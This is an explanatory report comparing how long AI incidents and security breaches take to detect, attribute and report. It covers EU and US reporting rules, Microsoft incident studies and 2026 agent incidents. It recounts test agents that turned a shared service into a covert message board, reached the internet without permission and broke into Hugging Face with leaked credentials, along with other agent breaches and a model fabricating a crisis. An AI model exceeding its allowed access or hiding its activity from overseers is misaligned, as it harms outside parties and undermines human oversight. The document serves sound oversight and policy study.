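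Attribution is slow for both breaches and AI incidents, but the slow part is usually identifying the intruder in a breach and explaining the system's behaviour in an AI incident. Equifax learned how the intruders got in long before anyone publicly named them. The hospital with the faulty chatbot knew from its contract who had supplied it, but needed a month to learn why it gave the wrong dose. The time it takes to find a culprit in cybersecurity is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to explain a model's behaviour. It is a better guide to cases in which an unidentified agent comes from outside, as in the Hugging Face breach.

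### Permission

An intruder has to get access that nobody meant to give, which can leave traces such as a series of failed password attempts, a login from an unusual country or an unfamiliar program on a server. Security teams have spent decades building alarms for such traces. The hospital's chatbot would not have set off any of these alarms, because it ran on the right server under the right account.

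Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That made its predictions look good on old records, but it didn't help identify patients whose sepsis nobody had yet noticed. The tool read only records it was allowed to read, so a search for unauthorised access would have found nothing wrong.

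This difference tends to make detection slower for AI, though AI systems and intruders differ less than they seem to. Mandiant's *M-Trends* report covering 2011 found that attackers had used valid credentials in every case and that only 54% of the compromised machines contained malware. Much of the attackers' activity on victims' computers looked like the work of employees.

The North Korean IT workers are an even closer comparison to a faulty AI system, because their employers hired them and gave them their passwords. Their median of 122 days gives a rough idea of how long misconduct can last when access is authorized. The estimate is rough because these workers also lie about who they are, which a faulty AI system usually doesn't do.

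Security teams look for such people by learning what behaviour is normal and investigating departures from it. The same method could catch an agent that suddenly cancels three times as many prescriptions as usual. It would be much less useful against a chatbot that gives wrong doses in answers of the same length as its correct ones. To catch those errors, the hospital needs someone who can check the doses, such as a pharmacist, and security teams don't normally include one.

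Once someone has noticed the problem, investigators can complete part of the attribution faster if the AI system was authorised. An authorised system has an account, a supplier and usually a version number, so they can often establish whose it is from a contract and a log. When an intruder uses a stolen password, investigators first identify the employee it belongs to.

### Concealment

Spies work hard to stay hidden. The Mandiant report describes intruders who clear system logs and disguise their changes to files, which can make it almost impossible to reconstruct what they stole. Most AI faults involve no such concealment. The chatbot's wrong dose, for example, was plainly visible in the transcript. AI incidents should therefore be faster to detect and attribute when no opponent is hiding the evidence, though a fault can still go undetected for years, as the bias in Obermeyer's study did.

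Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have observed deception in leading models, but they call it "a mere engineering problem". They argue that developers can examine a deceptive model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect the deception. Investigators can't examine a human intruder's brain in the same way. Still, if an agent deletes records or gives a false account of its actions, investigators lose much of the advantage they would otherwise have over those investigating intrusions.

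### Ransom notes and proof

Attackers told 14% of Mandiant's clients about the breach in 2025. A criminal who wants money has to contact the victim eventually, which limits how long that kind of breach can go unnoticed. A fault such as a missing instruction in a chatbot leads to no ransom demand, so AI faults lack one of the things that reduced detection times for security breaches, which lengthens the delay in detecting them.

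A breach is also easier to prove. One confirmed login by an intruder is enough for the response team to start work. With a language model, someone first has to show that wrong answers have become more common, which adds to the delay even if the company keeps good logs.

Despite these differences, AI incidents could still follow the course that security breaches took. But companies will probably need more than a connection between their AI systems and the alarms they already have. They will also need tests of whether the systems' answers are right, and those tests differ from one use to another. A stolen password is much the same problem in a bank and a hospital, but a check on drug doses is useless for a program that ranks job applicants. Each field may therefore have to build its own monitoring.

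If immature monitoring is the main cause of delay, a company that improves its checks should find its next fault sooner, even if its models vary as much as before. Anthropic promised more sensitive checks after its 2025 faults, but the three Claude Code cases in spring 2026 are too few and too different from one another to show whether it now finds faults faster. Mandiant's median dwell time took nine years to fall below a month, and it rose slightly between 2016 and 2017.

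## The case that delay depends on who monitors and who must report

Better monitoring costs money, and a company that finds a fault in its own product may have to repair it, admit it and pay for the damage. On the institutional view, this explains much of the delay in detecting and attributing AI incidents. The companies that hold the records have little reason to search them and even less to report what they find. The people harmed, and the researchers and regulators who might help them, usually can't search the records. If this view is right, changing the rules on monitoring and reporting should change the delays even when the technology stays the same.

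### Reasons to look and reasons to tell

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a firm's AI product has a hidden fault. A search costs €1 million and is certain to find any fault. A quiet repair costs another €2 million, but if the firm must also report the fault, the repair, publicity and claims together cost €10 million. If the firm doesn't search and the fault exists, outsiders discover it with probability q, and that discovery costs the firm €30 million.

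| Choice | Expected cost, € million |
|---|---|
| Search and repair quietly | 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4 |
| Search and report | 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 |
| Don't search | 0.2 × q × 30 = 6q |

If q is 10%, not searching costs €0.6 million and is the cheapest choice. Searching saves money once q exceeds 23% for a firm that can repair quietly, but only once q exceeds 50% for a firm that must report what it finds. Between those two values, the duty to report makes not searching the cheaper choice, and the fault stays hidden for longer.

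Real firms also have engineers who care about users, and customers who leave when a product is bad. The pressure from customers leaving is strongest when the people harmed are the ones paying. Programmers complained when Claude's answers got worse, and Anthropic had to find out why. The Black patients in Obermeyer's study weren't the manufacturer's customers, so the manufacturer faced much less of this pressure.

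Companies that know about an incident can still take weeks to disclose it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month before telling Australia's government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. American law adds little pressure to disclose. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intentional access, and Fischer and Presta write that companies mostly bear no responsibility when an agent breaks into a system by itself.

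Information can also fail to reach the people within a company who need it. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) describes how OpenAI's security responders learned, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, that agents were using a shared software service as a message board, but the staff who led a later security response didn't know this. OpenAI also had a method of monitoring its models' written reasoning but hadn't switched it on for the evaluations involved. A retrospective test found that it would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

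### What a reporting system has to settle

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* divides the design of a reporting system into seven dimensions, based on nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and healthcare. The last column below adds how each choice could affect delay.

| Dimension | Options | Possible effect on delay |
|---|---|---|
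| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Fear of a fine can discourage early reports |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments | More kinds of reporter give more chances to notice |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | A victim of bias may have nowhere to report it |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazards, situations, near misses or harm | Near misses can expose a fault before it hurts anyone |
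| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | A duty speeds up disclosure of known incidents |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Employees may speak before their managers do |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, publication, audit or regulation | A warning helps others find the same fault |

Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability. An engineer won't report a mistake for others to learn from if the same office can fine the company. They suggest separate systems for the two goals and recommend separate channels for different kinds of reporter. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for groups such as pilots, flight attendants, dispatchers and technicians.

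*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes three channels under one national standard: mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. Voluntary reporting in American healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. A purely mandatory system would miss incidents outside its legal definition, which the other two channels would have to catch.

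The questions on the form affect attribution. Sidhu and colleagues compare the European Commission's template with the OECD's common reporting framework, which was published in 2025 and has 29 criteria. The Commission asks for the product's identity and software version. The OECD asks how people were using the system, how autonomous it was, whether several AI systems interacted, and whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. In Mr Hale's case, the Commission's questions would lead investigators to the agent's maker. The OECD's questions might also lead them to the nurse's instruction and the hospital's permission settings, but a company two days into an investigation may not know the answers.

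### The rules in force and the rules proposed

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Depends on high-risk rules that the EU has moved to postpone | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force for the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
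| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Take effect at the start of 2027 | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Proposed | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | None |

Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or ranks emergency calls. A provider has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate. On that timetable, Article 73 would cover almost no systems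 until the end of 2027.

Article 55 applies to companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. Its reporting deadline is vague, but a voluntary code of practice gives specific ones. Companies that sign the code promise a first report within 2 days for an incident affecting critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and began an inquiry. They consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach, because the Commission classes cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents only in non-binding guidance.

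California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident", according to Sidhu and colleagues. The first two are theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, which count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. According to Fischer and Presta, none of the incidents in which agents broke out of their test environments had clearly met this definition by the end of November 2026.

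The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would drop the requirement of death or injury for stolen weights and loss of control. A breakout might then count as "loss of control", which the bill's list of definitions does not define. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, an earlier draft allowed 15 days instead of 72 hours. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this clause targets laws like those of California, New York and Illinois.

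The bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). At the end of November, no federal law clearly required companies to report a breakout.

The White House has relied on pressure instead. On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord that commits them to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists no duty to report incidents among these commitments. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and the rest in August. A White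 House task force then declared notification and repair mandatory for all AI companies, but named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

A week later the task force held its first official meeting and discussed no new laws or rules. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders had warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and that one leader, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system. So an American company may now face an order to report with no stated deadline, form or penalty.

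### One late ambulance and five clocks

In a third invented case, an ambulance service ranks emergency calls with software that a software firm built on a large AI company's model. On day 0 the software gives a man with chest pain a low priority. The ambulance arrives late, and he survives with permanent heart damage. On day 40 the ambulance service reviews his complaint, notices the odd ranking and asks the software firm to look into it. On day 70 the firm concludes that the software probably caused the late arrival and tells the AI company.

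Suppose that Europe's high-risk rules are fully in force, and that the American rules apply too.

| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | Latest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Software firm | Firm or ambulance service becomes aware of a serious incident | Day 55 or day 70 |
| EU code of practice | AI company | It learns that its model was involved | Day 85 |
| SB 53 | AI company | It discovers a critical safety incident | None (day 85 if the case qualified) |
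| RAISE Act | AI company | It learns of a critical safety incident | None (about day 73 if the case qualified) |
| FRONTIER Act | AI company | It learns facts that support a reasonable belief | None (day 73 if the case qualified) |

Article 73 gives two possible reporting deadlines because "aware" is ambiguous. The ambulance service knew about the injury and the odd ranking on day 40, which would put the deadline 15 days later, on day 55. But the Act defines a serious incident as one that an AI system led to, so the firm could argue that nobody knew of one until day 70. It would then have to report immediately, because Article 73 also requires a report as soon as the provider finds a causal link reasonably likely. If the man had died, the earlier deadline would be day 50.

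No reporting deadline starts running before day 40. If the AI company reports on day 85, detection has taken 40 days, attribution 30 and reporting 15. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would save 12 of the 85 days, or 14%, and even an instant report would come on day 70. Noticing the bad ranking in half the time would save 20 days.

A deadline can still shorten the detection delay for others. Suppose a second ambulance service uses the same software. A warning on day 55 lets it check its own calls 30 days sooner than a warning on day 85, but only if the authority passes the warning on. Under the FRONTIER Act, reports would be confidential. State attorneys general could opt in to receive them. Congress and the President would get anonymised totals once a year, starting by January 2028, but these would be of no use to an ambulance service.

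### Deadlines that arrive before the answer

Under the stricter reading of Article 73, the software firm must report on day 55 but doesn't find a likely cause until day 70. Critics of short deadlines expect firms in this position to guess. Even a true guess can mislead if it is incomplete. For example, Anthropic's first explanation of the Claude Code complaints covered only one of three causes.

Staged reports remove most of the difficulty of reporting before an investigation is finished. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and under the Commission's template that report need only give the likely cause, with the definitive cause given in the final report. Signatories of the EU code update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The FRONTIER Act would let developers amend their reports. OpenAI waited to finish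 its internal investigation before telling Australia about the Medicare breach, but later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

Early reports can also be too vague to use. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open-ended questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. They suggest that reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. The same labels would also suit causes. A regulator who reads "cause unknown, software version 4.2, first noticed by a supervisor" on day 55 can at least order the firm to preserve version 4.2.

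### Events below the threshold

The American laws would not cover the late ambulance, the missing line in the hospital's chatbot or the cancelled blood thinner, because each harmed one person or a few and none involved stolen weights or a catastrophe. A high reporting threshold saves companies and regulators a lot of paperwork, but it also excludes small incidents that could warn of a larger one.

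A crash in December 1974 showed the value of such warnings in aviation. TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. In 1976 the FAA and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of near misses from pilots and controllers. NASA runs it and removes the reporters' names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that are promptly reported. AI has no widely adopted equivalent, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

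Mandatory reporting of every near miss could overwhelm the people who read the reports. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025 had reported a bad answer each week, a regulator would have received 80,000 reports a week. The FRONTIER Act would let the public submit reports, but officials would have to review only those from developers and could leave the rest unread.

Collecting reports from several groups uncovers more incidents than relying on one. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers added others. They also cite an estimate that the FAA's systems received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff contributed 7% of the total and added details to another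 7%. Reporting these collisions is mostly voluntary in the United States, so high coverage doesn't always require a legal duty to report.

A bird strike is also easy to notice, because the crew may hear a bang and a mechanic may find feathers. User reports, once a pharmacist had checked them, would probably have helped with the chatbot that gave wrong doses. But neither user reports nor near-miss reports are likely to expose diffuse harm such as the bias in the health algorithm.

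### An investigator with its own powers

CSET also proposes an independent agency to investigate the causes of significant AI incidents. The American model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Airlines must notify it of an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and relevant records. The manufacturer and the airline provide experts to help establish the facts, but the board writes the conclusions and keeps lawyers and insurers out of the investigation. Courts can't admit its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which reduces the risk that helping the board will hurt a company in court.

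AI companies have so far chosen their own outside investigators. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and gave it more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR reconstructed how the agents had worked together. But Singh recounts that it relied on AI to analyse so much text and had too little time to check all the results. The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI had investigated the breach and whether its planned repairs would work. METR stands by its main conclusions, but acknowledges that concern about whether developers would invite it again influenced some of its wording and redaction decisions.

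A board that could demand evidence, as the NTSB can, could investigate without being invited. In the ambulance case, it could get the software firm's instructions and the AI company's logs on day 41 instead of waiting for the two companies to cooperate. That could shorten the 30 days of attribution, though a thorough investigation may take longer than a company's own. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month and often needs one to two years for the final one. It also starts work only after someone has noticed a crash, so a similar board for AI would not shorten the first 40 days.

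### Reporting duties and faults that nobody has found

The hardest objection for the institutional view to answer is that nobody can report an incident they don't know about, and medicine offers some evidence for it. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared the harm that reviewers had found in hospital patients' records with what the hospitals had reported. About 60% of the harmful events had occurred in states with reporting systems, but 12% of all events met the states' reporting criteria, and hospitals had reported 1% of all events. Most of the events that hospitals should have reported but didn't were also missing from their internal incident systems. The inspector general concluded that hospitals had more often failed to identify these events than concealed ones they knew about.

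That study didn't compare hospitals before and after a reporting duty began, so detection might have been even worse without one. But it shows that a duty achieves little when staff don't recognise an incident. It also fits a broader version of the institutional view, since the reviewers found the events in records that the hospitals already had and could have paid someone to read.

American rules for driver-assistance software have the same limit. Since 2021 the road safety regulator has required carmakers to report certain crashes soon after learning of them. In roughly the first ten months they reported 392 crashes, 273 of which involved Teslas. The regulator cautioned against using the figures to compare companies, partly because some cars, including Teslas, send crash data to their maker automatically, while other makers may learn of a crash only from a customer and so have fewer to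 report.

To shorten detection, a rule has to make companies look for incidents, and one way to do that is to make them keep the evidence. The AI Act's high-risk rules require providers and deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. In the ambulance case, the logs of the call would still exist when the service asked about it on day 40. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers keep their audit reports until five years after they retire a model, but its reporting section has no provision on keeping logs.

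Audits can test whether monitoring works before an incident occurs. An auditor could plant a hundred wrong rankings in a copy of the ambulance software's records and measure how many the firm's checks find and how quickly. The FRONTIER Act would require annual outside audits of large developers and have licensed verifiers assess risk monitoring at the very largest. The White House accord calls for an internal team to check that detection works as intended, and the companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). These measures address detection more directly than any of the reporting deadlines do, but they cover the makers of models and not the ambulance services that use them.

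A law can also count the reporting deadline from the day a company should have noticed the problem. American rules on leaked medical records treat a breach as discovered on the first day that the organisation knew of it or would have known through reasonable diligence. Suppose a reasonable weekly check would have exposed the bad ranking on day 7. With a 15-day deadline, the report would be due on day 22, and a firm that first heard of the problem on day 40 would be 18 days late. Firms would no longer gain time by failing to check. But a court would have to decide what a reasonable check is, and Sidhu and colleagues found no standard requirements for monitoring AI systems that the court could use.

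## What one cloud provider's records show about AI and other services

Microsoft runs AI and conventional cloud services, and its engineers log failures of both in the same incident system. Its records therefore allow a rare comparison between AI and other software at the same company, under the same procedures. If AI incidents are harder to notice or explain, the difference should appear in these records.

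### How the researchers chose the incidents

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed Microsoft's incident records from June 2020, when OpenAI released its GPT-3 model, to February 2024. They counted an incident as AI-related if it belonged to a generative AI service, such as Azure OpenAI, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models, or if its title contained words such as "GPT" or "LLM". They excluded incidents that engineers were still working on. This produced hundreds of thousands of records, which they compared with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services over the same period.

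The researchers read a much smaller set of AI incidents by hand to study their symptoms and causes. All of these incidents were severe, none was a false alarm, and each record included a detailed explanation of the cause. The set excluded incidents that nobody had explained, so it provides little evidence of how often attribution fails.

### Who noticed, and how long repairs took

| Measure | Generative AI | Other services |
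|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people instead of monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Mean time to mitigate, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

One of Microsoft's automatic monitors opens an incident when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. The people in the first row include engineers and customers.

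The monitors on AI services missed more real problems and also raised more false alarms. If engineers lower the 4% threshold, a monitor catches more failures but raises more false alarms, so a new threshold alone probably won't fix a monitor that does worse on both, because it is measuring the wrong thing or the service's normal behaviour is too erratic.

The figures for distinct monitors are harder to interpret. On average, each monitor that raised an alarm reported about four AI incidents, compared with 1.3 in other services. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that AI services need a wider variety of monitors. But the comparison incidents came from the rest of Microsoft's cloud, where different services presumably have their own monitors. A sample from many services would include more distinct monitors even if no single service had a wider variety.

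Time to mitigate runs until engineers have restored the service, which they often do before they have repaired the underlying fault. Company policy required the researchers to hide the real numbers, so they published scaled ones. A unit could be an hour or a day. The ratio is still meaningful: AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long on average. (The paper also gives a figure of 1.83, which doesn't match its own averages.)

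Some of the extra time comes from the way people report problems. A monitor's alert names the failing service and often links to a troubleshooting guide, whereas a customer may only know that something is broken. Of the AI incidents reported by people, engineers had to pass 14.3% to another team, compared with 9.3% of those reported by monitors. But reporting can't explain the whole difference, because AI incidents still took longer than other incidents when Chen and colleagues compared only those reported by monitors. They also took longer at every level of severity and for every type of repair.

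The repairs also differed. In other services, engineers resolved 54.7% of incidents with a quick improvised fix, such as blocking one customer who was overloading the system. Such fixes resolved only 22.4% of AI incidents. AI incidents more often needed changes to code, settings or hardware.

### One symptom, several causes

Suppose the hospital's chatbot suddenly returns gibberish. The cause could be a worn-out GPU (the type of chip that runs most large AI models), a wrong setting, a bug in the code or a mistake by the customer. Chen and colleagues found that each symptom of the severe AI incidents could come from several causes, so engineers had to test the possibilities one by one. They couldn't rely on the most common cause either, since none dominated:

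| Cause of severe AI incidents | Share |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as faulty chips or networks | 27.2% |
| Configuration | 24.5% |
| Bugs in the code | 21.5% |
| Incorrect use by customers | 14.1% |
| Operators' mistakes | 12.7% |

*TSGuard* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in about 1,300 incidents from Microsoft's GPU clusters between April 2023 and March 2024. In one case, a user reported a GPU error that disappeared after a restart and returned when training resumed. The user's software package and the machine it ran on had different versions of a driver, the program that lets software use the GPU, and the GPU itself was fine. Half of all the incidents took more than 52.5 hours to mitigate.

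Reports from users made diagnosis harder. Among ten incidents with the same cause, Yang and colleagues typically found five to eight substantially different descriptions of the problem. Users couldn't inspect the hardware, and Microsoft's engineers couldn't see the details of users' tasks. Evidence can therefore be split between parties in ordinary technical support, as it was in the case of Mr Hale's cancelled prescription.

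It is less clear that AI is worse in this respect. Yang and colleagues contrast their cases with conventional systems, where a symptom can point directly to its cause, but they base this on earlier studies rather than a matched set of incidents. Chen and colleagues mapped symptoms to causes only for AI. A slow website can also have a dozen possible causes. And more than half of the incidents in *TSGuard* involved GPU faults, which are hard to diagnose for reasons unrelated to how a model reaches its answers.

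### New technology or new services

Most of the severe AI incidents were of kinds familiar to cloud operators. Degraded performance, such as slow or failed requests, accounted for 49.8%, and failed deployments for 35.7%. The remaining 14.5% involved invalid outputs, where the service appeared to work but returned something wrong. These were poor answers (10.7%) and faulty content filters (3.8%), which let harmful text through or blocked harmless text.

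The technology should affect detection most when outputs are invalid, and Chen and colleagues say that users often had to report these incidents. Invalid outputs made up 14.5% of severe AI incidents. Even if they made up the same share of all AI incidents and people reported every one, people would still have reported about 28% of the remaining AI incidents, twice the share in other services. So something other than invalid outputs must account for much of the gap between AI and other services.

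One possible explanation is that the AI services were newer. At the time of the study, 45.9% of them were still in development or in preview (open to customers before the official release). Many of their monitors were adapted from ones built for other kinds of service. Demand was also growing fast, and after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the number of AI incidents rose to nearly ten times its level in the GPT-3.5 period.

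The whole gap could arise because some AI services were new and still unfinished. For the overall figure to reach 38.3%, people would have to have reported about 67% of incidents in the unfinished services. This assumes that people reported 13.7% of incidents in finished AI services, as in other services, and that finished and unfinished services had incidents in proportion to their numbers. A figure of 67% is high, but possible for a product with few working monitors.

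A fair test would compare new AI services with other new services, but Chen and colleagues didn't match their comparison set by age. Even if the gap exists because AI services are new, it may not close with time. Companies keep replacing their models, chips and supporting software, so engineers may have to rebuild their monitors before the old ones have matured.

Evidence from outside Microsoft also points towards ordinary engineering problems. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open models and found that they stemmed mainly from the software environment, settings and deployment rather than flaws in the models. But we can learn little about subtly wrong answers from people who report that a program won't run.

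### What the records leave out

The Microsoft study records who noticed a problem but not how quickly they noticed it, so it doesn't measure detection delay. A customer may complain within a minute of a crash, while a monitor may take a week to register a slow decline.

One outage shows why the stages need separate measurements. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, reconstructed a major ChatGPT failure on 10 April 2024:

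| Time | Event | Minutes since complaints rose |
|---|---|---|
| About 17:30 | Users' complaints rise sharply | 0 |
| 17:56 | OpenAI starts investigating | 26 |
| 20:39 | It identifies the problem | 189 |
| 20:49 | It releases a repair | 199 |
| 20:56 | It confirms that the service has recovered | 206 |

Detecting this outage took less than half an hour, finding the problem took nearly three hours, and the repair took ten minutes, so attribution took up most of the time to mitigate. The outage was unusual, however. Across the incident reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published by August 2024, the median time to resolve a problem was about an hour. That figure leaves out detection, because it is measured from when the company begins investigating. Only 33 of the 537 reports came with a postmortem, so outsiders seldom learned the cause.

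Microsoft's records also don't measure harm to people. An outage that delays a thousand office workers counts as a severe incident, but a wrong drug dose in a fluent answer goes unrecorded unless someone complains. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of failures in systems that serve language models, warns that silent failures are under-represented in incident records because most companies have no way to detect them. The true share of invalid outputs at Microsoft may therefore have been well above 14.5%.

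### Whether the gap has narrowed since early 2024

The closest later figures also come from Microsoft. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers all 156 high-severity incidents on one platform for running AI models between April and June 2025. Monitors caught 115 of them (74%) before any customer complained, compared with 61.7% in the earlier study.

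The two sets of incidents are too different to prove that this apparent improvement is real. The later set includes only serious failures on a single platform, and serious failures tend to be easy for a monitor to spot. About three quarters of them produced the standard server error code 500, and only about five of the 156 involved invalid outputs. As with dwell time in cybersecurity, the mix of cases may explain the improvement.

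Repairs remained slow. A quarter of the incidents in April 2025 took more than about 32 hours to mitigate, and a quarter of those in May took more than about 49. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the rise to manual repairs. They don't report how long detection took. They also have no comparison data from conventional services, so their study can't show whether the gap with other software has narrowed.

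*AIDA* (Wenbin Wu, 2026) compiles 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers from January 2025 to October 2026. The registry helps measure how often services fail and for how long, but outages are among the easiest AI incidents to notice.

Estimates of detection time are much weaker. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) examined 36 public incidents and found a median detection time of 72 hours overall and 2 hours for infrastructure faults. It is plausible that infrastructure faults are detected faster, but Bajaj chose and labelled the cases, only four were infrastructure faults, and one of the 36 was the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, which involved a conventional accounting system.

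Agents may be harder to monitor than the services in Microsoft's records. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, even though the system had more than 4,000 software tests. In one case, an error page got into the text the model was summarising, and the model reported a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face that had never happened. A person reading the agent's output eventually caught about 70% of the silent failures. That share can't be compared with Microsoft's 38.3%, because Wu included only failures that the automatic checks had missed.

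Only four of the 22 were fabrications of this kind, and they lasted hours or days. The other 18 had more conventional causes, such as a skipped deployment step, a file in the wrong place or an error message that nobody received. The longest delays occurred at untested connections between components. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the system's governance checks had prevented none of them, but that the checks added afterwards could stop 87% from recurring.

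## How long the AI agent incidents of 2026 took to detect and trace

Microsoft's records show who noticed a failure but not how long it had been going on. The timing is better documented for several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents reached computers that should have been closed to them. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their stored transcripts afterwards and published what they found. Most of these incidents happened during tests of the models' hacking skills, which the companies run without the usual safeguards to measure the most a model can do.

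### What OpenAI's staff saw between May and July

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran in a closed research environment at OpenAI, where they shared an internal service that supplied software packages. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on this service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the service into an unplanned message board. By 26 May some agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the service.

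According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, people at the company saw signs of this at least four times before they connected it with Hugging Face.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did | Days since 12 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No response mentioned | About 14 |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged odd network activity, and responders traced it to a hacking test and found the message board | Advised that the test need not stop | 46 |
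| 5 July | The service had crashed late on 4 July, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known routes | 54 |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity linked to the same service | Stopped the tests and began the investigation that led to Hugging Face | 68 |

The people leading the response to the July crash still didn't know about the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

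The detection delay was about 14 days if one team's sighting counts as detection, and 68 days if only the alarm that made OpenAI stop the tests counts. The starting point is also uncertain, because agents first wrote a stray file to the service on 20 April, 90 days before that alarm. That file was harmless, though, and would have meant little to an engineer.

Conventional monitoring worked fairly well here. Security tools raised the alarm on 27 June and 19 July, and a crash is easy to notice. The problem was how people responded to the warnings. OpenAI says this was partly because agents can misbehave in new ways that fit neither its safety categories nor its security ones. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after monitoring flags a worrying action. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.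 This rule would probably have stopped the test if the 27 June alarm had counted as severe.

### When Hugging Face noticed

According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face's timeline of the attack runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, after its security team had cut network access. The agents began using other people's leaked Hugging Face credentials on about 10 July. They first got confidential data out of the company's production systems early on Saturday 11 July, so they were inside those systems for about two and a half days.

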